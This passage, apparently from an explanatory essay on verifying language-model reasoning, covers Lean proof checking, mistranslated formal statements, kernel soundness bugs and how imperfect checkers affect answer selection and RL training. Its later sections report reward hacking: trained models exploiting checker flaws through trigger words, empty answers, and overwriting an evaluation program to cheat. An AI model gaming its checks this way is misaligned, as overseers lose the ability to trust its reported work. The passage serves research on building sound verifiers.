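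For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs to fix the faults it had found, repeating this until a proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam contest it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. Experts graded the final proofs, so these results don't depend on the model's own checks.

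Repeated checks help only with faults that the verifier can sometimes detect. If it has a 10% chance of detecting a fault each time, 64 checks will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. If it can never detect that kind of fault, 64 checks are no better than one. Shao and colleagues have good evidence that such blind spots were rare in contest problems, but much less evidence about other kinds of mathematics.

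### Allowing only valid steps

Another approach is to prevent a model from writing invalid steps. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) does this with a tool called LogicGuide. The model first translates the premises of a problem into formal logic. Each time the model is about to draw a conclusion, a theorem-proving program lists every conclusion that follows in one step, and the model must choose from that list. From "every dog is a mammal" and "Sam is a dog", it can conclude that Sam is a mammal, but not that Sam is a cat.

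The tool guarantees that each conclusion follows from the formal premises, but not that the premises match the original text. Guided models formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions, mostly because they had missed a "not" when translating. More often, a bad translation left them unable to conclude anything. When no conclusions remained, they said they didn't know 78% of the time, whereas models without the tool usually guessed. Guided models could also choose valid steps that didn't lead to an answer.

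LogicGuide also helped with training. Poesia and colleagues tested it on true-or-false logic puzzles using STaR, which fine-tunes a model on successful solutions. Training LLaMA 13B on unguided solutions with right answers brought no meaningful improvement, because so many of the answers were guesses. Training on all guided solutions with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80% after one round, but some of those solutions also ended in a guess. Accuracy reached 86% when the researchers kept only solutions that LogicGuide had certified all the way to the answer.

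Some of the benefit carried over to problems that are hard to formalise. Poesia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to logic puzzles, then tested it without the tool on ReClor, a set of reasoning questions from standardised exams. Training on ordinary solutions raised the score from 52.5% to 58.3%, and training on guided ones raised it to 65%. This suggests that training on valid steps can make the generator itself more reliable, although the experiment was small and the models are now old.

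### What a verifier can learn from examples

People supply LogicGuide's rules of inference, while step reward models and proof graders have to learn theirs. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work out how many examples this takes. They assume the learner has to pick a good verifier from a finite family H that contains a perfect one.

The easiest goal is a verifier that is usually right about chains like those in its training data. The learner sees chains marked as correct, or with their first wrong step, and picks any verifier that agrees with all the marks. To have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs no more than

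(1/ε)(log |H| + log(1/δ))

examples, where |H| is the number of verifiers in the family. A verifier with a higher error rate than ε agrees with m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, so with enough examples all the bad ones probably drop out. With a million possible verifiers and both ε and δ at 1%, about 1,840 examples are enough.

However, this guarantee holds only for chains from the same source as the examples. If a generator rewrites each rejected step until the verifier accepts it, the new chains no longer come from that source, and the generator is in effect searching for the verifier's mistakes. The step reward models failed in a similar way.

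A safer goal is a verifier that, on most problems, rejects every faulty chain, however unusual. Balcan and colleagues show that learning one takes no more sample problems than the formula gives, if there are finitely many possible steps and each problem has only a few correct proofs, all of which the learner sees. The learner can then treat every first step away from those proofs as an example of a mistake. But the verifier also rejects valid proofs that the learner's source would never produce.

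Most problems of interest have many proofs, and a learner may see only one random correct proof of each. It can still avoid accepting faulty chains by accepting only those that pass every candidate verifier consistent with the examples so far. But without further assumptions, the number of examples it needs can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers, |H|, rather than its logarithm.

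To see why, divide all possible chains into a million groups, one of which is faulty, and let each candidate verifier reject a different group. Each correct proof rules out only one group as the faulty one, so after 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups could still be faulty. A verifier that accepts at least half of the correct chains must accept chains from many of these groups, and has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting some from the faulty group.

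Learning a verifier takes far fewer examples when the family of possible verifiers has a suitable structure. Suppose there are 20 possible rules of inference, and each verifier accepts exactly the chains in which every step uses a rule from a particular subset. There are about a million such verifiers, but the number of examples needed grows with the number of rules rather than the number of verifiers, because each correct proof confirms every rule it uses. Nobody knows whether valid reasoning in ordinary language has this kind of structure. Formal logic does, and since people have already written down its rules, a formal proof checker doesn't need to learn them from examples.

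## Formal proof checkers and what they leave unchecked

Lean, the language in which AlphaProof writes its proofs, is also a proof checker. A theorem in Lean has a formal statement and a proof object, which contains every step of the argument. A small program, the kernel, checks that the object proves the statement. Here is a complete theorem:

`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

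It means that for any two claims p and q, if "p and q" is true, then so is "q and p". The letter h stands for a proof of the assumption "p and q". The conclusion comes just before `:=`, and the proof just after.

Lean treats a claim as a type, much as "whole number" is a type of data, and treats a proof of the claim as an object of that type. A proof of "p and q" is a pair, a proof of p followed by a proof of q. The proof above takes the second part of h and then the first. The kernel checks that this gives a proof of q followed by a proof of p, as "q and p" requires. It would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because that pair has a proof of p where a proof of q is needed.

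For long proofs, people and language models use tactics, which are commands that search for a proof object and build it, rather than writing the object out themselves. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search", because the kernel should reject any invalid proof object that results from a faulty tactic or a model's mistake.

In Lean, an author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry". overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces Lean with a theorem that 2 = 2, whose whole proof at first is "sorry". That gap is easy to see, but a gap can also be in an earlier result that the theorem uses. The editor then still shows the two blue ticks that mark a proved theorem, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem exposes the gap. Ordinary Lean proofs need at most three standard axioms,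 and "sorry" appears in the list as an extra one.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel compares a proof with the formal statement and has no access to what the author meant. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the result that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it, because a statement can be well formed without being true.

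Anyone who tried to prove this version would soon find the mistake. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes one in the Lean statement of a formula from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work. When a model translated the statement back into ordinary language, the result seemed faithful to the original. But two of the statement's assumptions contradicted each other, so any conclusion could be proved from them. The project now has an automatic test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary claim. If the old proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory.

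The obvious remedy is to read the statement carefully, but some statements are very long. Buzzard's examples include a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom has a verified proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This makes sense if a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but the proof can't rule out a wrong definition that made the theorem easier to prove.

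### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by its models. The models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. By 12 November, three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

The known error rate of three in roughly 400 papers, or less than 1%, is weak evidence of how many of the papers without Lean code are wrong, because it counts only mistakes found in the first five weeks. Nobody has reported how many of the papers experts had read closely by then. If they had read 40, three bad papers would mean an error rate of 7.5%. The three papers may also share a single mistake. The absence of retractions among the papers with Lean code doesn't show how much Lean helped either,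 since OpenAI may have found it easier to formalise the simpler results.

Lean code also doesn't always support a paper's main claim. Buzzard reports that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't include a statement of the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. The corollary is impressive in its own right, but someone who saw only that the code compiled could easily think Lean had confirmed the whole conjecture.

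### How well models translate mathematics into Lean

*AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a translation that compiles also has the correct meaning. The test used 771 theorems with no public Lean version, most of them from the library of Mizar, an older proof language. Each system received each theorem and its proof in ordinary language and had four attempts. The table shows the percentage of theorems for which at least one attempt succeeded.

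| System | Compiled | Right theorem with a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, answering directly | 89.4 | 23.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 92.2 | 41.9 |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100.0 | 72.5 |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100.0 | 79.8 |

Code from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, compiled more often than Claude Code's but stated the right theorem less often, so compiling is a poor guide to meaning. The best combination produced code that compiled for every theorem, yet it failed on about a fifth of them. To pass the test in the last column, a translation needed two language models to each approve both the Lean version and a translation of it back into ordinary language, so the test probably rejected some good translations.

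AIProver did better partly because its training rewarded getting the theorem's meaning right. A complete proof of the wrong theorem earned a reward of 0.30, while an unfinished proof of the right theorem earned 0.50. An automatic tool checked whether a translation matched a known correct one by trying to prove each from the other. The tool must not be too powerful, because any two true theorems imply each other, so a strong prover could wrongly match a translation with an unrelated theorem. A new theorem has no known correct version to compare with, so a person or a model has to judge the translation.

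A verifier with an unreliable translator is unsound even if its kernel is perfect. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that translates answers into Lean and then proves them. About 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

Experts make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents formal statements, written and reviewed by people, of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then checked the statements and found mistakes in 11. For seven other papers, they found that the theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, has had 511 corrections of this kind.

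In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used sets of Lean problems. Their automatic checks flagged 4,833 possible faults, and a program could confirm 398 of them with certainty, for example by proving a counterexample. Others included missing assumptions and problems that had become simpler in translation. Provers get undeserved credit for theorems with contradictory assumptions and can't prove false ones, so their scores may be too high or too low. AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated problems without much harm, but a score on such problems doesn't measure what it seems to.

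### A correct Lean proof of a faulty argument

Even when the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to turn the argument into Lean code that compiled. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model found the right factors and returned a correct proof of the same theorem.

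*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction". It is useful to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it makes Lean much less useful for checking a model's chain of thought, because the translator can repair the mistake the check was supposed to find.

Bastounis and colleagues also found differences between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean proof that came with it. One lemma in the paper controls a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate differs in its content and its proof. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say the paper's own argument needs the usual review by mathematicians, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

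They also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In general, resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. But this result covers all possible texts, including very strange ones, so we can't infer from it how often a good translator will fail on an ordinary paper.

### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. The proof was invalid and relied on a bug in how the kernel handled certain complicated data types. According to Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of False,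 the claim that can never be true. Any statement follows from False, so the bug made everything provable. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

The bug also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs. Comparator builds the proof in a sealed-off environment and checks that it proves exactly the statement in a trusted file. It then passes the proof to Lean's kernel, a separate checker or both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that one separate checker, nanoda, did not have the bug. But nanoda recently had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

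Using several checkers protects well against accidental errors. If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in 1,000 by chance, and their errors were independent, both would accept one in a million. This calculation doesn't apply when someone knows a bug in each checker and writes a proof that exploits both.

AI has made bugs easier to find. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found an earlier kernel bug that July with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, although the bug did not affect comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports fixes in September for three more, which AI systems had found by attacking the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Lean's manual nevertheless advises people to treat unreviewed AI proofs as if they came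 from an attacker.

Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and 36 now take part in a public comparison. Breitner thought the real solution was a checker with its own proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working towards this for years with a checker written in Lean itself, described in *Lean4Lean*. Breitner started in July by having Claude build a checker that justified each step in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It was too slow for practical use, but the work eventually led to con-leche, which has a formal proof of its soundness. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, which very few mathematicians doubt.

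### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that every complex number at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except for the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function is closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof also covers the part of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that concerns Dirichlet L-functions.

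Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities had applied four tests from Buzzard's post and declared "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

1. Does the formal statement say the right thing? Mathlib already had a short statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adapted it to suit this proof.
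2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof. This can be a serious obstacle. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 processor cores.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found that they were the same.
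4. Is the proof valid? Lean's own kernel, con-leche and several other checkers all accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that contained no running code, so nothing hidden in the original could interfere.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it did not support one construction in the proof.

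All this shows that the theorem is true, but not why. In the essay for Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. This is a reasonable standard for mathematicians who want to understand a proof. But someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis holds has better evidence here than for most published theorems, which typically rest on the judgment of a few reviewers.

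### Using Lean during the search

A proof checker can also help a model find a proof. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general language model with no special training in writing proofs, works with Lean throughout the search. The system handles each theorem as follows.

1. The model writes a proof in ordinary language and translates it into Lean. If Lean reports errors, the model revises the proof, up to 20 times.
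2. If this fails, the model plans a way to split the theorem into smaller results, or lemmas. It writes a Lean proof of the theorem that takes the lemmas for granted, with "sorry" in place of their proofs.
3. Lean checks this outline. If it passes, the theorem will be proved as soon as all the lemmas are.
4. Another call to a language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant and really easier than the theorem. If they aren't, the system tries a different plan.
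5. The system stores the lemmas and treats each one as a new theorem. Any later part of the search can use a lemma once it has a proof.

Kung and colleagues tested LEAP on 60 olympiad-style problems, half "basic" and half "advanced". With two runs at each problem, LEAP solved 42, or 70%. They compare this with under 10% for general models on their own. That figure fits the results for single attempts, which succeeded 4.6% of the time on the basic problems and 0.2% on the advanced ones. With 128 attempts at each problem, Gemini alone solved seven of the 60, or about 12%. One run of LEAP makes many calls to the model, so the comparison isn't between equal amounts of work.

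Gemini's main difficulty was writing valid Lean. When Kung and colleagues gave it a correct proof in ordinary language to translate, it solved no more problems in 128 attempts than before. Lean's error messages helped much more. On the basic problems, one attempt with up to 20 revisions solved 36.6%, compared with 20% for 128 separate attempts without feedback. Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents gained less from being told only that their work had failed. Lean's messages also show where a proof failed and what remains to be proved. But the model has to be able to use that information. Goedel-Prover-V2, a smaller model specially trained in Lean, did worse with revisions (6.6%) than with 128 separate attempts (10%).

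Sharing lemmas across the search also helped. Without it, LEAP's score fell from 83.3% to 73.3% on the basic problems and from 56.7% to 40% on the advanced ones. LEAP still solved only two of 14 geometry problems, because olympiad geometry is very awkward to express in Lean without special tools.

Kung and colleagues tested the reviewer in step 4 on only one problem, the hardest for LEAP in the 2025 Putnam contest. The system proved it within two runs with the reviewer, but failed in all eight runs without it. In one of the failed runs, the system rewrote a theorem in more detail, then proposed a lemma that turned the details back into the original theorem. Every step was valid, so Lean reported no error, and the system repeated this loop until its budget ran out. The reviewer is a fallible language model, but its mistakes can only waste time or make the system miss a proof, because the final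 result must still pass Lean's check.

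## What happens when the checker makes mistakes

Most systems lack a sound verifier such as Lean. Developers usually check programs with a limited set of tests and longer answers with another language model, and both accept some wrong answers.

Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are right, T the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then pT of all answers are right and accepted, and (1 − p)F are wrong and accepted. An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

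pT / (pT + (1 − p)F).

Suppose that the checker accepts 90% of right answers (T = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (F = 0.1). If the generator is right half the time (p = 0.5), 90% of accepted answers are right. If p is 10%, then 9% of all answers are right and accepted, and another 9% are wrong and accepted, so only half of the accepted answers are right. If p is 0.1%, wrong answers outnumber right ones by 999 to 1, and fewer than 1% of accepted answers are right. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease, because most positive results are false alarms.

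For 99% of its accepted answers to be right when p is 0.1%, this checker could accept only about one in every 110,000 wrong answers. A sound verifier has an F of zero, so its accepted answers are always right, however small p is.

### Why more attempts do not help

For a given problem, every attempt that passes has the same chance of being right, whether it comes first or thousandth. A longer search makes it more likely that the system returns an answer, but doesn't make that answer more reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance of success for a system that makes N attempts and picks at random among those that pass:

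(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a = pT, and s = pT + (1 − p)F is the chance that an attempt passes. With p at 10% and the checker above, the system succeeds 9% of the time with one attempt and 43% with ten, but never more than 50%. With p at 0.1%, 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a right answer. But on average about nine right answers and 999 wrong ones pass the check, and the system can't tell them apart.

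When a system has only one attempt, an imperfect checker can make its results worse. Iyengar studied a coding agent that repaired faults in real software, with a language model judging the repairs. Without the judge, the agent fixed 32.5% of the faults. Releasing only the repairs that the judge rated at 0.5 or higher lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent had no second try.

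Asking several judges would help a lot if their mistakes were independent. If an answer had to pass three independent judges, each with T at 0.9 and F at 0.1, the combined T would be 0.729 and the combined F would be 0.001. With p at 0.1%, this would raise the reliability of accepted answers from under 1% with one judge to 42%.

However, real judges often make the same mistakes as each other. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one brought almost no benefit, because it raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the success rate with 64 attempts rose by 4.8 percentage points. Gupta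 and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

### Repeated sampling with imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured these limits on short Python problems. They used the problems' original tests as the checker and much larger test sets to find which accepted programs were actually correct. One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also dropped everything after the decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

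Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the checker. For several of them, the accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring these models up to GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

Across a set of problems, accepted answers also become less reliable as a search goes on. The generator solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where p is lower. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B gets 87% of attempts right on the easier 58% of problems and 13% on the rest. They also estimated that the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The table shows the results these estimates imply if the system returns the first program that passes.

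| Attempts allowed | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it's best here to stop after two attempts, even if computing costs nothing. In the experiments, when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested. If errors do enough harm, it's best not to use the model at all. But the best limit varies a lot between models. The Code Llama models' reliability fell slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

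### How often real checkers are wrong

Programs that compare a final answer with a known one mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as 0.5 when the answer key has 1/2. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematical answers that such matchers accept are right. But the matchers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics on average, and 35% to 58% on general science questions. The share they accept depends heavily on their settings. Four set-ups of widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct answers written in other forms. Matchers accept wrong answers less often, but one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more.

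Tests of programs tend to err in the opposite direction, by accepting wrong programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that longer tests rejected, although on inspection only about half of these programs were wrong. A deliberate search found a wrong repair that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. Having a language model write better tests may not solve this, since 61.9% of the tests in one attempt were defective and rejected a repair known to be good.

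Model judges usually accept too many answers. On MATH-500, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. If the generator were right 10% of the time, only about 22% of the answers this judge accepted would be right, while all the answers the matcher accepted would be right. Some judges also accept replies that contain no solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted short, meaningless replies 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

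These tendencies have exceptions. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends on what it checks and who built it, rather than on whether it is a program or a model. Even with Lean, a wrong answer can pass if the translation into Lean is bad.

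### Better generators make subtler mistakes

A checker's error rates also depend on whose answers it checks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without seeing the right answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Its F, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, therefore rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

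Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. In a larger check by another model, obvious errors did become less common as the generators improved.

The same pattern appears with tests, which catch a smaller share of a stronger model's mistakes. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found fewer wrong programs among those accepted from stronger models. Both findings can hold because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose that the tests accept every right program, and that the weak model is right 5% of the time and the strong one 85%. With Iyengar's pass rates, about 78%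 of the weak model's accepted programs are then right, compared with about 95% of the strong model's.

If the checker gives scores, developers can partly correct for this by raising the pass mark, but a test that only passes or fails a program has no pass mark to adjust. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models more often than from the smaller. When Iyengar set the pass mark separately for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often.

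Judges are also worse at recognising right answers to hard problems, where the generator most needs checking. Gupta and Joshi report that judges in Zhou and colleagues' experiments rejected 49% of right answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

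### Training on wrong rewards

In training, a checker's mistakes become wrong rewards. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, right answers earn T on average and wrong ones earn F. Wen and colleagues' formulas for valid and invalid chains of thought apply here too, with T and F in place of α and β, so the average advantages are

right answers: (1 − p)(T − F)/σ

wrong answers: −p(T − F)/σ.

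Here σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. The difference T − F, which statisticians call Youden's index (J), determines the direction of learning. Right answers become more likely if J is above zero, and wrong answers become more likely if it is below zero. If J is zero, the rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

By this measure, training tolerates errors much better than selection. The checker with T at 0.9 and F at 0.1 has a J of 0.8 whatever p is. When right answers are rare, most of the answers it rewards are wrong, but it also rejects nine out of ten wrong answers, and training makes the rejected answers less likely. On average, wrong answers become less common, though slowly, because the model has few right answers to learn from. This assumes the errors are random. If the checker always accepts one kind of wrong answer, training always reinforces that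 kind.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share b of wrong answers to a question changes at the rate

−η(J/σ)[b(1 − b)]²,

where η is the learning rate. As long as the model sometimes answers correctly, b shrinks towards zero if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and grows towards 1 if J is negative. The errors therefore affect how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. With J at 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

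Rad and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while corrupting its rewards at random. As predicted, its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. But training budgets are limited, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in these experiments scored 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

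The formula may explain why false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. For example, J is 0.3 both when T is 0.4 and F is 0.1 and when T is 0.9 and F is 0.6. When nearly all answers are wrong, σ is about 0.30 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. The gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers, J/σ, is therefore about 1.0 with few false positives and only 0.6 with many.

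Some models learn well even when the checker is often wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025) that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, which lowers J to 0.2. With correct rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

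The Qwen result may overstate how well learning survives bad rewards. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Random rewards have a J of zero, so they shouldn't teach the model which answers are right. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, this model could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It had therefore probably seen many of the problems before, and almost any training might have brought out what it had memorized. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains. The doubt affects much of the evidence, since 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model.

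### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with errors that depend on something in the answer, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the checker. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the problems and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%. The table shows their pass@1 after training, in percent.

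| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in one common layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything with a certain harmless word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything with a word linked to a bad habit | 0.6 | 2.0 |

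Random errors did fairly little damage, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Rejecting one layout did almost no damage, because the models learned to use another. The harmful errors gave a model full reward for a wrong answer whenever it produced a specific trigger.

When the harmless word was rewarded, the model learned to put it in its answers. Soon nearly every answer earned full reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward left to learn from and progress stopped. The answers that used this word were mostly sound, so the model kept what it had learned by then. The other word usually appeared in answers where the model wrote out a computer program and made up the program's output instead of doing the sum. Rewarding that word made this habit more common, until the model could hardly add.

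To find out what separates these cases, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. They measured how common each phrase was before training, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average by the true standard. Common phrases found in worse answers led to collapse, while common phrases found in better answers only stopped progress early. Rare phrases found in worse answers did little harm, because they disappeared before the model could exploit them.

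A checker's error rate at the start of training is a poor predictor of how good the trained model will be. In one comparison, one version of a checker accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and another accepted them on one side only. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse models, probably because it taught them to aim too high or too low. Another checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included almost all the right answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual, though later.

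J isn't a reliable warning either, because it changes as the model learns. When the checker accepted near misses, F rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, leaving J close to zero.

Reward hacking means gaining reward through a flaw in the check instead of doing the task. It also happens with checkers that nobody has sabotaged, as with the rules that only listed trains and the step reward models that gave full marks to an empty opening sentence. Gupta and Joshi describe ten training runs on mathematics with a model as the judge. Five collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another experiment, a model that could overwrite its evaluation program eventually cheated in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems honestly.

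But many models never find the flaw in their checker. In one task, eight models could overwrite the checker, but only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Weak tests for MBPP problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by at most 0.2 points, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. A flaw does the most damage when the model finds it early and can easily repeat what worked.

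### What the remedies cost
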